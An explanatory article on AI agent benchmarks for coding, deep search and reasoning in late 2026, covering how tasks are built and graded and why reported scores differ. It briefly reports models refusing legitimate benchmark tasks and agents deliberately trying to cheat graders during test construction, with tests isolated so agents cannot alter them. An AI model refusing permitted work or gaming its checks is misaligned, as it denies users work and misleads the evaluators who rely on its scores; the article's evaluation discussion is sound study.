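# Benchmarks for AI agents in coding, deep search, office work and reasoning, and how far their scores can be trusted

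## What is an agent benchmark, and what goes into its score?

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mainly of questions, and a program compared the model's answers with a key. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files, until it hands in a result. An agent benchmark grades that result. Developers publish scores on such benchmarks when they release a model, usually in a table beside the scores of competing models. The main agent and reasoning benchmarks of late 2026 cover coding, deep search of the web, office work and hard problems in science, mathematics and logic.

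In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the new model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors develop it. GPT-6 Astra's score was measured under one set of test conditions, and changing almost any of them can change the result.

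### How testing an agent differs from asking questions

A test made of single questions has a simple setup. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 hard multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each. Each question comes with a short template for how the model should reply. Evaluators word the template differently, but the wording usually makes little difference for modern models.

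An agent needs an environment to work in. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a test script and a container, which is a sealed-off computer system that the tester can start fresh for every attempt. The agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, sometimes hundreds of times. Each action changes the environment, so a file deleted by mistake at step 10 is still missing at step 200. The agent's own account is poor evidence of success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says at the end that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

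Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster of computers in Google's cloud, up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the cluster. The cluster killed any container that went over its memory allowance, even for a moment. Epoch AI found that some companies that host models returned error messages or cut answers short, which lowers a model's score if the tester counts those as wrong answers.

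### The parts of the 57.9%

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 percentage points. The maintainers made it from version 3.0 by removing eight tasks, fixing 19, and recalibrating the time and computing power that each task allows. Scores depend heavily on the version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a copy of the leaderboard from a company that supports the benchmark, lists its scores as 34.1% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. The maintainers now number releases so that users can tell which old results still hold. When the first digit changes, everyone must run the test again, but when only the second changes, earlier runs just need regrading. Version 4.1, for instance, has the same 66 tasks and new test scripts.

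Two of the eight tasks were removed because they were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five. A whole benchmark can also become saturated, when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Two more tasks were removed because their solutions had become public. This is a form of contamination, in which tasks or answers are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks but marks them with a unique string of characters, so that developers can filter them out of training data if they choose to. A private test set, which the testers never publish, protects better against contamination, but outsiders cannot inspect its tasks for errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave private test sets 45% of the weight in the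 September 2026 version of its overall index.

Limits on time and computing power are also part of the test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely use up. Tighter limits can badly distort a result. In a separate test of attacks on recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a cap of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

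The harness is the software that gives the model its task, tools and memory, and passes its actions to the environment. OpenAI does not name the harness behind the 57.9% in its announcement, but does say that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts or answers, which affects the cost of a run. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting should therefore expect a lower score. The top setting can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's leaderboard run cost about $3,300, or $50 a task, while Claude Sonnet 5's cost $9,600 and scored 12.4%.

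A score reported for one model can include work done by a second. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that touch on security or biology, and testers often let a different model take over when it does. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by Vals AI, another independent tester, reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this help. The score falls to 79.03% if every task that needed help counts as a failure.

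The remaining parts are the number of trials, the grader and the averaging rule. A trial is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. On Terminal-Bench, the grader is a set of automatic tests, and a trial passes only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of trials that pass, averaged over tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a typical rule, which averages the trials within each task, then averages the tasks with equal weight, and counts errors, timeouts and refusals as zero.

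OpenAI does not give the number of trials behind the 57.9%, but five per task is the smallest number that fits. On 66 pass-or-fail tasks, no whole number of passes gives 57.9% with one to four trials per task. Five trials per task make 330 trials, and 191 passes out of 330 is 57.9%. The leaderboard's figure for the same model, 58.2%, corresponds to 192 passes out of 330. If both scores rest on five trials per task, they differ by one pass.

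Artificial Analysis ran the same 66 tasks three times each. The settings in its column below come partly from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI | Leaderboard (Snorkel AI's copy) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.9% | 58.2% ± 2.8 | 59.1% |
| Harness | not stated | Codex, OpenAI's own | mini-swe-agent, a simple open one |
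| Reasoning effort | best result at any setting | maximum | maximum |
| Trials per task | not stated; five would fit | not stated; five would fit | three |
| Limits per task | not stated | 8 hours | 8 hours and 500 steps |

The three scores are close, but scores don't always agree this closely. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% on the leaderboard, where it ran in Anthropic's own harness, and 52.0% in Artificial Analysis's test. Scores also go out of date quickly. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was first in Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%.

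### Summarising repeated trials

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on 500 coding tasks. They found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences grow into different approaches to the problem. Testers therefore repeat each task, and they can summarize the results in several ways.

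The simplest way to combine repeated trials of a task is to average them. If an agent passes three trials out of five, the task contributes 0.6 to the pass rate. This average is also called pass@1, because it estimates the chance of success in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

An agent's score depends on how the benchmark summarizes repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts. On average, it will score 60% if the benchmark reports the mean, about 99% if at least one attempt must succeed (1 − 0.4⁵), and about 8% if all five must succeed (0.6⁵).

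In practice nobody knows the true chance of success, so testers estimate these quantities from the trials they have. If an agent passed c of its m trials on a task, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the formulas are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For each task, pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one pass, and pass^k is the share that contain only passes. If an agent passes six of ten trials and k = 2, pass@k is 87% and pass^k is 33%. The benchmark's score on either measure is the average over all tasks.

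The gap between pass@k and pass^k is smaller for real agents than in the 60% example, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 63.5% for Devstral-2, an open model from the French company Mistral. If the model had the same chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would have been 99% and its pass^5 about 10%. The actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. It solved about half the tasks in all five attempts and about a quarter in none, so its results varied between attempts only on the remaining quarter. Pass@1 alone cannot distinguish such an agent from one with a moderate chance of solving every task.

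Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check several attempts and keep one that succeeded. Pass^k is more suitable for an agent that deals with customers unsupervised. Comparing one developer's pass@k with another's pass@1 is misleading, because extra attempts can raise the score. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI reports both figures and labels them.

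### Kinds of grader

Automatic tests run the agent's code or check the state the agent left the system in. They are fast and repeatable and cost little to run, but correct work can fail them if it takes a form the test writer did not foresee. An answer key is even simpler, but it works only when a question has one short, settled answer.

Reports, slide decks and financial models need a more flexible way of grading. A rubric lists requirements that are graded separately, and vague requirements lead to inconsistent grades. Another language model often does the grading, either against the rubric or by choosing the better of two submissions. Model judges can handle thousands of submissions, but their grades vary from run to run, and they can favour work from their own model family. Artificial Analysis therefore uses judges from three developers to grade office work. Testers still use human experts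 as the standard for checking model judges, but human grading is slow and expensive.

The score also depends on the grader's rule for partial success. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows across several business applications, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with credit for each completed objective and a zero for any broken restriction. In the same runs, it completed every objective without breaking a restriction on only 41.6% of the workflows.

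### What the four areas try to capture

Coding benchmarks measure whether an agent can write, repair and operate working software. They have the most mature graders, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Deep-search benchmarks measure persistence and judgement in finding information. BrowseComp, the best known, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check.

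Office benchmarks come closest to ordinary paid work. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, agents work through business projects that span several weeks and thousands of files, and produce the kind of documents a manager would expect. Good work is hardest to define in this category, and graders rely heavily on rubrics and comparisons. Reasoning benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can work out an answer it cannot recall or look up. Many still use single questions without tools. Others, such as ARC-AGI-3, place an agent in an unfamiliar environment whose rules it must discover by acting.

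### Who relies on the scores

Companies use benchmark scores to choose which model to buy or build on, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported gain of 3% might justify a switch. Forecasters use scores from successive models to estimate how fast AI is improving, but they cannot join results from different versions of a benchmark into one trend line. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 83.1% on one version of Terminal-Bench and 34.1% on another.

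Developers also use test results to decide how to release a model safely. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its internal risk framework, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company strengthened its protections as a result. The evidence included benchmarks and expert assessments. Flawed tests can mislead customers, and OpenAI has warned that they can also misrepresent a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to release.

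Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a score that was hard to interpret. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

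## What do coding benchmarks ask of an agent, and how do they grade the work?

Most coding benchmarks for agents follow a design that Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023 with SWE-bench. They collected real problems from open-source software, asked models to fix them, and graded the fixes with tests that the models had not seen. Later benchmarks use harder tasks, shorter instructions and stricter graders. Some grade how well an agent wrote the code as well as whether it works.

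### How SWE-bench works

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which also records every past change. When users find a bug, they describe it in a report called an issue. A developer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes and often includes new tests. A project maintainer reviews the request and either merges it into the code or rejects it.

Jimenez and colleagues worked backwards from pull requests that maintainers had already merged. According to Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page from a Princeton University project that compares agents, the tasks come from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task has the same steps:

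1. Testers restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. They give the agent the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix or the tests that came with it.
3. The agent reads the code, edits it and hands in a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.
4. Testers apply the patch and run two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The second group passes both before and after that fix.
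5. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user enters 29 February. The hidden test enters that date and checks that the program accepts it. If the agent's patch stops the crash but also makes the program accept 30 February, an older test for invalid dates may fail, in which case the agent gets no credit. It also gets no credit if it finds the faulty line but repairs it badly.

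This design lets testers build many tasks with little work, because the projects' developers have already written the problem, the solution and the tests. The developer's fix also proves that each task can be solved. But the developer wrote the tests to check that particular fix, so they may require a function name or error message wording that isn't in the issue, and a good patch can fail as a result.

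### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In 2024, partly to deal with this problem, OpenAI and the original team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed and judged sound. Later audits still found errors. Verified became the standard coding test in launch announcements.

Even with a fixed list of 500 tasks, testers have not always run the same ones. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. For example, some of their tests need network access, and some old versions of the code conflict with the software they depend on. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it fixed the remaining tasks and ran all 500 for later models. These omissions can affect scores, since a model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score about 72%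 on all 500 if it failed the rest.

Verified no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard for 1 September 2026 has Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. All three ran in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and the gap between first and third place is four of the 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged $1.29 and less than ten minutes per task. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

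Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor. It keeps the basic design but uses larger problems, some of which might take a professional hours or days. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with 11 in a public set, 12 in a held-out set, and 18 in a commercial set of private codebases that belong to start-ups.

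Published scores usually refer to the public set of 731 tasks. Scale AI built this set from code under strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL. Anyone who distributes software built on such code must generally release it under the same licence. The company expects this to discourage AI developers from training on the code, but a legal deterrent can't guarantee that the code stays out of training sets. The 276 commercial tasks are better protected because their code was never public.

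When Scale AI first tested leading models on the public set, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%, while most top models scored above 70% on Verified. Scale AI also reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the commercial set, about five points below its public result. Contamination of the public tasks or harder code at the start-ups could explain this gap.

SWE-bench Pro remained difficult for about a year. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* tracker lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, at 93.0%. Anthropic measured this score in November 2026 at maximum effort, averaged over five trials. It used its own standard setup, whereas Scale AI's first results came from a harness called SWE-Agent, so some of the rise from 23% may come from the change of harness.

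### FrontierCode's tasks

A maintainer might reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it duplicates a function the project already has or changes files unrelated to the problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that patches from high-scoring models often had such faults. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

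More than 20 open-source developers wrote the first version's 150 tasks, drawing on 36 repositories they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine several past pull requests, and others start from a request a maintainer wrote freely.

The instructions describe the task in about a third as many words as SWE-bench Pro uses, and give the project's general rules for tests, style and linting (automatic checks for common mistakes and untidy code). A human contributor would receive the same information. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, including which existing functions to reuse and how the project usually names things.

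Lu and colleagues grade each patch on six qualities, or axes, and use a different kind of check where the quality calls for it.

| Axis | What the patch should do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solve the problem | Runs hidden tests, and for complex tasks first adapts them to the patch |
| Regression safety | Leave the rest of the program working | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
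| Mechanical cleanliness | Meet the project's build, lint and style rules | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Include tests that capture the desired behaviour | Runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Change only what the task requires | Checks which files changed, by how much and sometimes in what way |
| Code quality | Follow the project's conventions and stay readable | Has a language model score the changes against a written requirement |

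One of the newer methods is to check the tests that the agent writes. FrontierCode rejects a test that passes on the old code, because it would not have caught the bug. In the calendar example, an agent might repair the bug but add a test for 1 March, a date the old program already handled correctly, and that test would be rejected. A test that always fails would meet this requirement, so the check only works alongside others that run tests on the repaired code.

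Scope checks test whether an agent's changes stay within set limits. A maintainer can list the files the agent may or may not touch and limit the number of changed lines. A language model examines the patch to check finer limits, such as whether all the changes fall within one function.

The third method deals with tests that are too rigid. If a task requires a new function without naming it, one developer might call it `read_date` and another `parse_date`. Hidden tests that call `parse_date` would fail the first developer's code because of the name alone. Cognition's tool mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the code around them, until the names match. The grader then runs the tests as usual. This accepts a wider range of good solutions, but a bad edit could fail a correct patch or pass a broken one.

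Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a lazy or deliberately wrong solution past the grader. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to make sure the grader accepts it. Four more solutions of varying quality, also written by the author, are used to make sure the scores are in a sensible order. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Cognition keeps the finished tasks private and offers to run the benchmark for any model developer.

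### How FrontierCode calculates a score

The maintainer divides the requirements into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result or a change far outside the task's scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability, which a maintainer would like but might not insist on. Each requirement has a weight.

If a patch meets every blocker, its score is the weight of the requirements it meets divided by the total weight. For example, if the weights add up to 10 and the patch loses 3 for unclear code and weak style, it scores 0.7. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, even if it meets every other requirement.

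Cognition runs each model five times on every task at every available effort setting. If an agent's five patches for a task score 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0 and 0, its average for that task is 0.46. Cognition averages the results at each setting and publishes the highest average. If a model scores 46% at medium effort, 52% at high and 49% at maximum, the leaderboard shows 52%.

Cognition also calculates a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocker. In the example of five patches, the pass rate is 60% and the score is 46%, so the patches that passed had an average quality of about 77% (46 divided by 60). Another agent could also score 46% by passing every time with mediocre code, so the two figures together are more informative than either alone. Most reports of the benchmark, including Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* chart, give only the score.

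One task from the first version, taken from the C++ project jsonschema, shows how much a blocker can matter. The maintainer asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning in the program. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" to each message and print it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems, even if the user hadn't asked for detailed output.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the `LOG_WARNING()` function and found the existing warnings. But when a warning ran over several lines, it consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. If a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, though, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer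 had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement, so these patches scored zero.

The example is a good argument for grading more than behaviour, since the fault is real and hidden tests alone would miss it. But a score of zero is harsher than ordinary practice, where the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the lines in a few minutes. FrontierCode grades the first submission, so its scores underestimate what an agent could achieve with one round of feedback.

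The first version was hard for the models of June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The best open model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% on the same sets.

### What changed in FrontierCode 2.0

Models improved quickly over the summer, and Cognition replaced most of this material with a harder version on 27 October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more repositories, with more work on security and on making programs faster. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of the previous version, 1.1.

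Tasks also have 43% more blockers, and failing any one brings the score to zero. For example, if an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each blocker, a 43% rise from seven blockers to ten would lower its chance of meeting all of them from 48% to 35%.

Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning conditions that the instructions do not state but that a careful developer would infer. For example, an issue may report a bug in one part of the program when the same bug also exists in a closely related part. An agent that fixes only the reported part has followed the instructions but left the bug in the other part.

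Human fixes don't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project merged, because reviewers found cases that the original had missed. During one automated audit, an agent discovered a security hole in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer.

The models' scores are further apart on the harder version. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and leads by about 28 on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped behind three models from other companies that it had beaten on version 1.1. Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it designs it, runs it and competes on it, but this result doesn't suggest that the new version favours SWE-2.

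### Terminal-Bench

FrontierCode and the SWE-bench family give the agent a repository that needs a change, while Terminal-Bench gives it a computer and a job to do on it. Each Terminal-Bench task has an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution, which proves that the job is possible. The tests usually check only the final state, not how the agent reached it.

In one task from version 4.0, the agent has to write a faster replacement for a function in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function checks whether two networks have the same structure. The instruction describes how the hidden grader works. The grader first compares the replacement's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones. It then times both on pairs of 300-node networks, where the replacement must be at least 5,000 times faster.

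The speed requirement applies to the geometric mean of the results, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Speed-ups of 2,000, 5,000 and 12,500 would just qualify, since their geometric mean is exactly 5,000. An agent whose mean speed-up is 4,900 fails the task, as does one that made no progress.

Cognition contrasts this Terminal-Bench task with FrontierCode. The task's instructions state exactly what the grader will measure, so it tests whether the agent can solve a hard, well-defined problem. FrontierCode leaves part of the problem unstated and tests whether the agent can guess what a maintainer would want. Both abilities matter at work, and an agent may be much better at one than the other.

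Since version 3.0, from 2026, Terminal-Bench has run its tests in a separate container from the agent's. When a trial ends, it copies the agent's files into this second container. The agent never has access to it, so it can't alter the tests or leave behind a program that interferes with them. The maintainers also keep the files, which lets them regrade old trials after they correct a test.

Terminal-Bench gives agents access to the open internet, but its instructions forbid searching for solutions or hints to the specific task. Its developers report that this restriction works surprisingly well. The instructions also include the time limit.

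More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. Model judges and human reviewers assessed each proposal, and each finished task went through automatic checks and test runs. Some runs checked that the reference solution passed, while in others an agent tried to pass by cheating, which exposed weak tests. Runs by leading agents helped show whether the instructions made sense. Experts in the relevant field then compared the instructions with the tests, looking for requirements that appeared in only one of them.

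The tasks reach well beyond software. The first release of version 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven domains, and agents had to produce results as varied as:

- source code, databases and compiled programs
- trained machine-learning models
- computer chip designs and mechanical drawings
- mathematical proofs that a computer can check
- musical scores
- scientific analyses and decisions about business processes

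Agents write code in most of these tasks, but often as a means to another end, so a low score could reflect weak knowledge of chip design or music notation as much as weak programming. Some failures don't reflect ability. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors came from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

### DeepSWE and FrontierSWE

Two other coding benchmarks often appear in launch tables. DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, a company that makes coding data for AI developers. It has 113 tasks set in 91 active repositories, and Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page lists the languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution, in a format that Terminal-Bench's developers created.

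Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Epoch AI notes that this makes contamination less likely, because there is no merged fix that a model could have seen in training. Agents also work without internet access. Each task has a handwritten grading program that checks what the finished software does and doesn't require a particular implementation. This avoids a common weakness of SWE-bench, whose tests came from pull requests and were written for a different purpose. An agent runs the whole set four times, and the published score is the share of those 452 attempts that pass.

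FrontierSWE tests much longer work. Its September 2026 version has 34 tasks and gives agents up to 20 hours for each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page. In one task, the agent rebuilds git, the program most developers use to track code changes, in the programming language Zig. In others, it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity or trains a model to forecast the weather.

FrontierSWE scores each attempt from 0 to 100%, because few agents would finish its tasks perfectly and a pass-or-fail grade would hide most of the differences between them. It averages five attempts per task, and the leaderboard also shows the best and worst of the five so readers can see how consistent an agent is. Its developers run every model at maximum effort in their own minimal harness, proximus. Testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of agent time, though many tasks can run at once.

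### Scores in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest published score on FrontierCode 2.0 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports 49.1% for the new model, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table combines these figures with the results Cognition published two weeks earlier.

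| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Effort setting for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% | Xhigh, one below maximum |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | best of those tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | best of those tested |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1% | medium |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | best of those tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | best of those tested |
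| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% | best of those tested |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | best of those tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | best of those tested |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | best of those tested |

The most expensive setting doesn't always score highest. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at maximum effort and scored lower than it did at Xhigh. At high effort, it cost $6.72 per task and scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which cost $12.82.

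OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the following week. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI claims that Sol, the cheaper model, scored within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

Franzen reports FrontierSWE v2 scores of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The three models rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0, but the two benchmarks score work differently. A FrontierSWE score is the average progress an agent makes on very long projects, so an agent could score 69.9% without finishing any of them. FrontierCode gives no credit for an unacceptable patch, even if it was close to acceptable. The higher scores on FrontierSWE therefore don't show that its tasks are easier.

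Coding benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on four tests as of September. Its 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE matches the OpenAI figure that InfoQ (2026) reported.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
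| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |

Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored about a point higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but got less than half of Fable's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. SWE-2, which Cognition built by training Kimi K3 further, came first on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but was far behind GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0. Open models compared much less favourably with the best closed ones on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on DeepSWE, where they appeared to have caught up by September.

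Outside testers can also run the newest coding benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combines 132 tasks from FrontierCode 2.0, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 technical questions from SWE-Atlas, another Scale AI benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs each agent three times on each task and weights the three benchmarks equally. The combined index is useful for quick comparisons, but two agents with the same total can have very different scores on the individual benchmarks.

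## How is the ability to search the web in depth tested?

A grader can check an agent's code by running it, but checking the result of a web search requires knowing the right answer. The simplest solution is to use questions with an answer key. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, and developers still report scores on it when they launch models. Leading models now answer about nine in ten of the questions correctly. Newer benchmarks use recent facts, fixed collections of documents, or tasks whose answers are lists and reports.

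### Writing a question backwards

InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reports that each BrowseComp question writer started from a fact and worked backwards to a question it answers. The question combines several clues, each of which fits a very large number of people, works or events. The answer is therefore hard to find but easy to check.

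One example question published by OpenAI asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, has a backstory involving help from selfless ascetics, and is known for humour. The character also had a television show that aired between the 1960s and the 1980s and ran for fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. *BrowseComp* (2026), by OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models and search engines, describes a run in which an agent had only one round of searching for this question. The agent made two broad searches, found many characters who speak to the audience and never gave an answer. Someone who already suspected Plastic Man could check each clue in a few minutes.

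A question was accepted only if several OpenAI models failed to answer it, including an early version of Deep Research, the company's agent for long web searches. The answer also could not appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. The questions were meant to take most people more than ten minutes and to have short answers that would not change over time.

An author who works backwards from an answer knows that it fits the clues but cannot search the whole web to rule out a second one. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that OpenAI encouraged authors to choose topics they knew well and to add clues that would make a second answer less likely. OpenAI later removed 21 questions because their answers were wrong or ambiguous.

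People find the test hard too. They attempted 1,255 of the questions and answered 29.2% of them within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the answer key, so people gave the official answer to only about a quarter of the questions they attempted. The mismatches could be people's mistakes or errors in the key.

An agent submits an explanation, an exact answer and its level of confidence. A judge model compares the exact answer with the answer key. OpenRouter's judge, for example, accepts "1988-96" for "1988 to 1996" but rejects a different person or place. There is no partial credit, and the explanation does not affect the score.

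### What the short answers measure and leave out

BrowseComp mainly rewards persistence, because an agent has to drop bad leads, reword its queries and combine clues from different pages. OpenRouter tested the effect of persistence by limiting the number of search rounds. Using the same search engine each time, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% with one round, 66.5% with up to five and 89.0% with up to 25. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Opus 5 with one round (46.3%) but lower with up to 25 (82.4%), so the ranking of two models can depend on how many rounds they are allowed.

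BrowseComp leaves out much of what a researcher does after finding the pages. A correct answer gets the same credit whether the agent took it from an official archive or guessed it. The agent never has to explain why two good sources disagree, weigh evidence for a recommendation or work out what a vague request means. OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, compared it to programming competitions, which are useful tests of coding agents but cover only part of a programmer's work.

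### From 51.5% to 91.5%

In April 2025, GPT-4o scored close to zero even with web access, according to Weights & Biases. The o1 model scored nearly 10% without any web access, and Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained for this kind of browsing, scored 51.5%. Deep Research solved some questions every time and failed others in all 64 attempts. When OpenAI gave it the answers to the questions it had always failed, it found supporting evidence for most of them.

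By June 2026, the scores had risen above 80%. A table in R&D World (2026) lists 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 reached 93.3% when several agents worked together on each question, but that result isn't comparable with a single agent's score.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table has four models close together:

| Model | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
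| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

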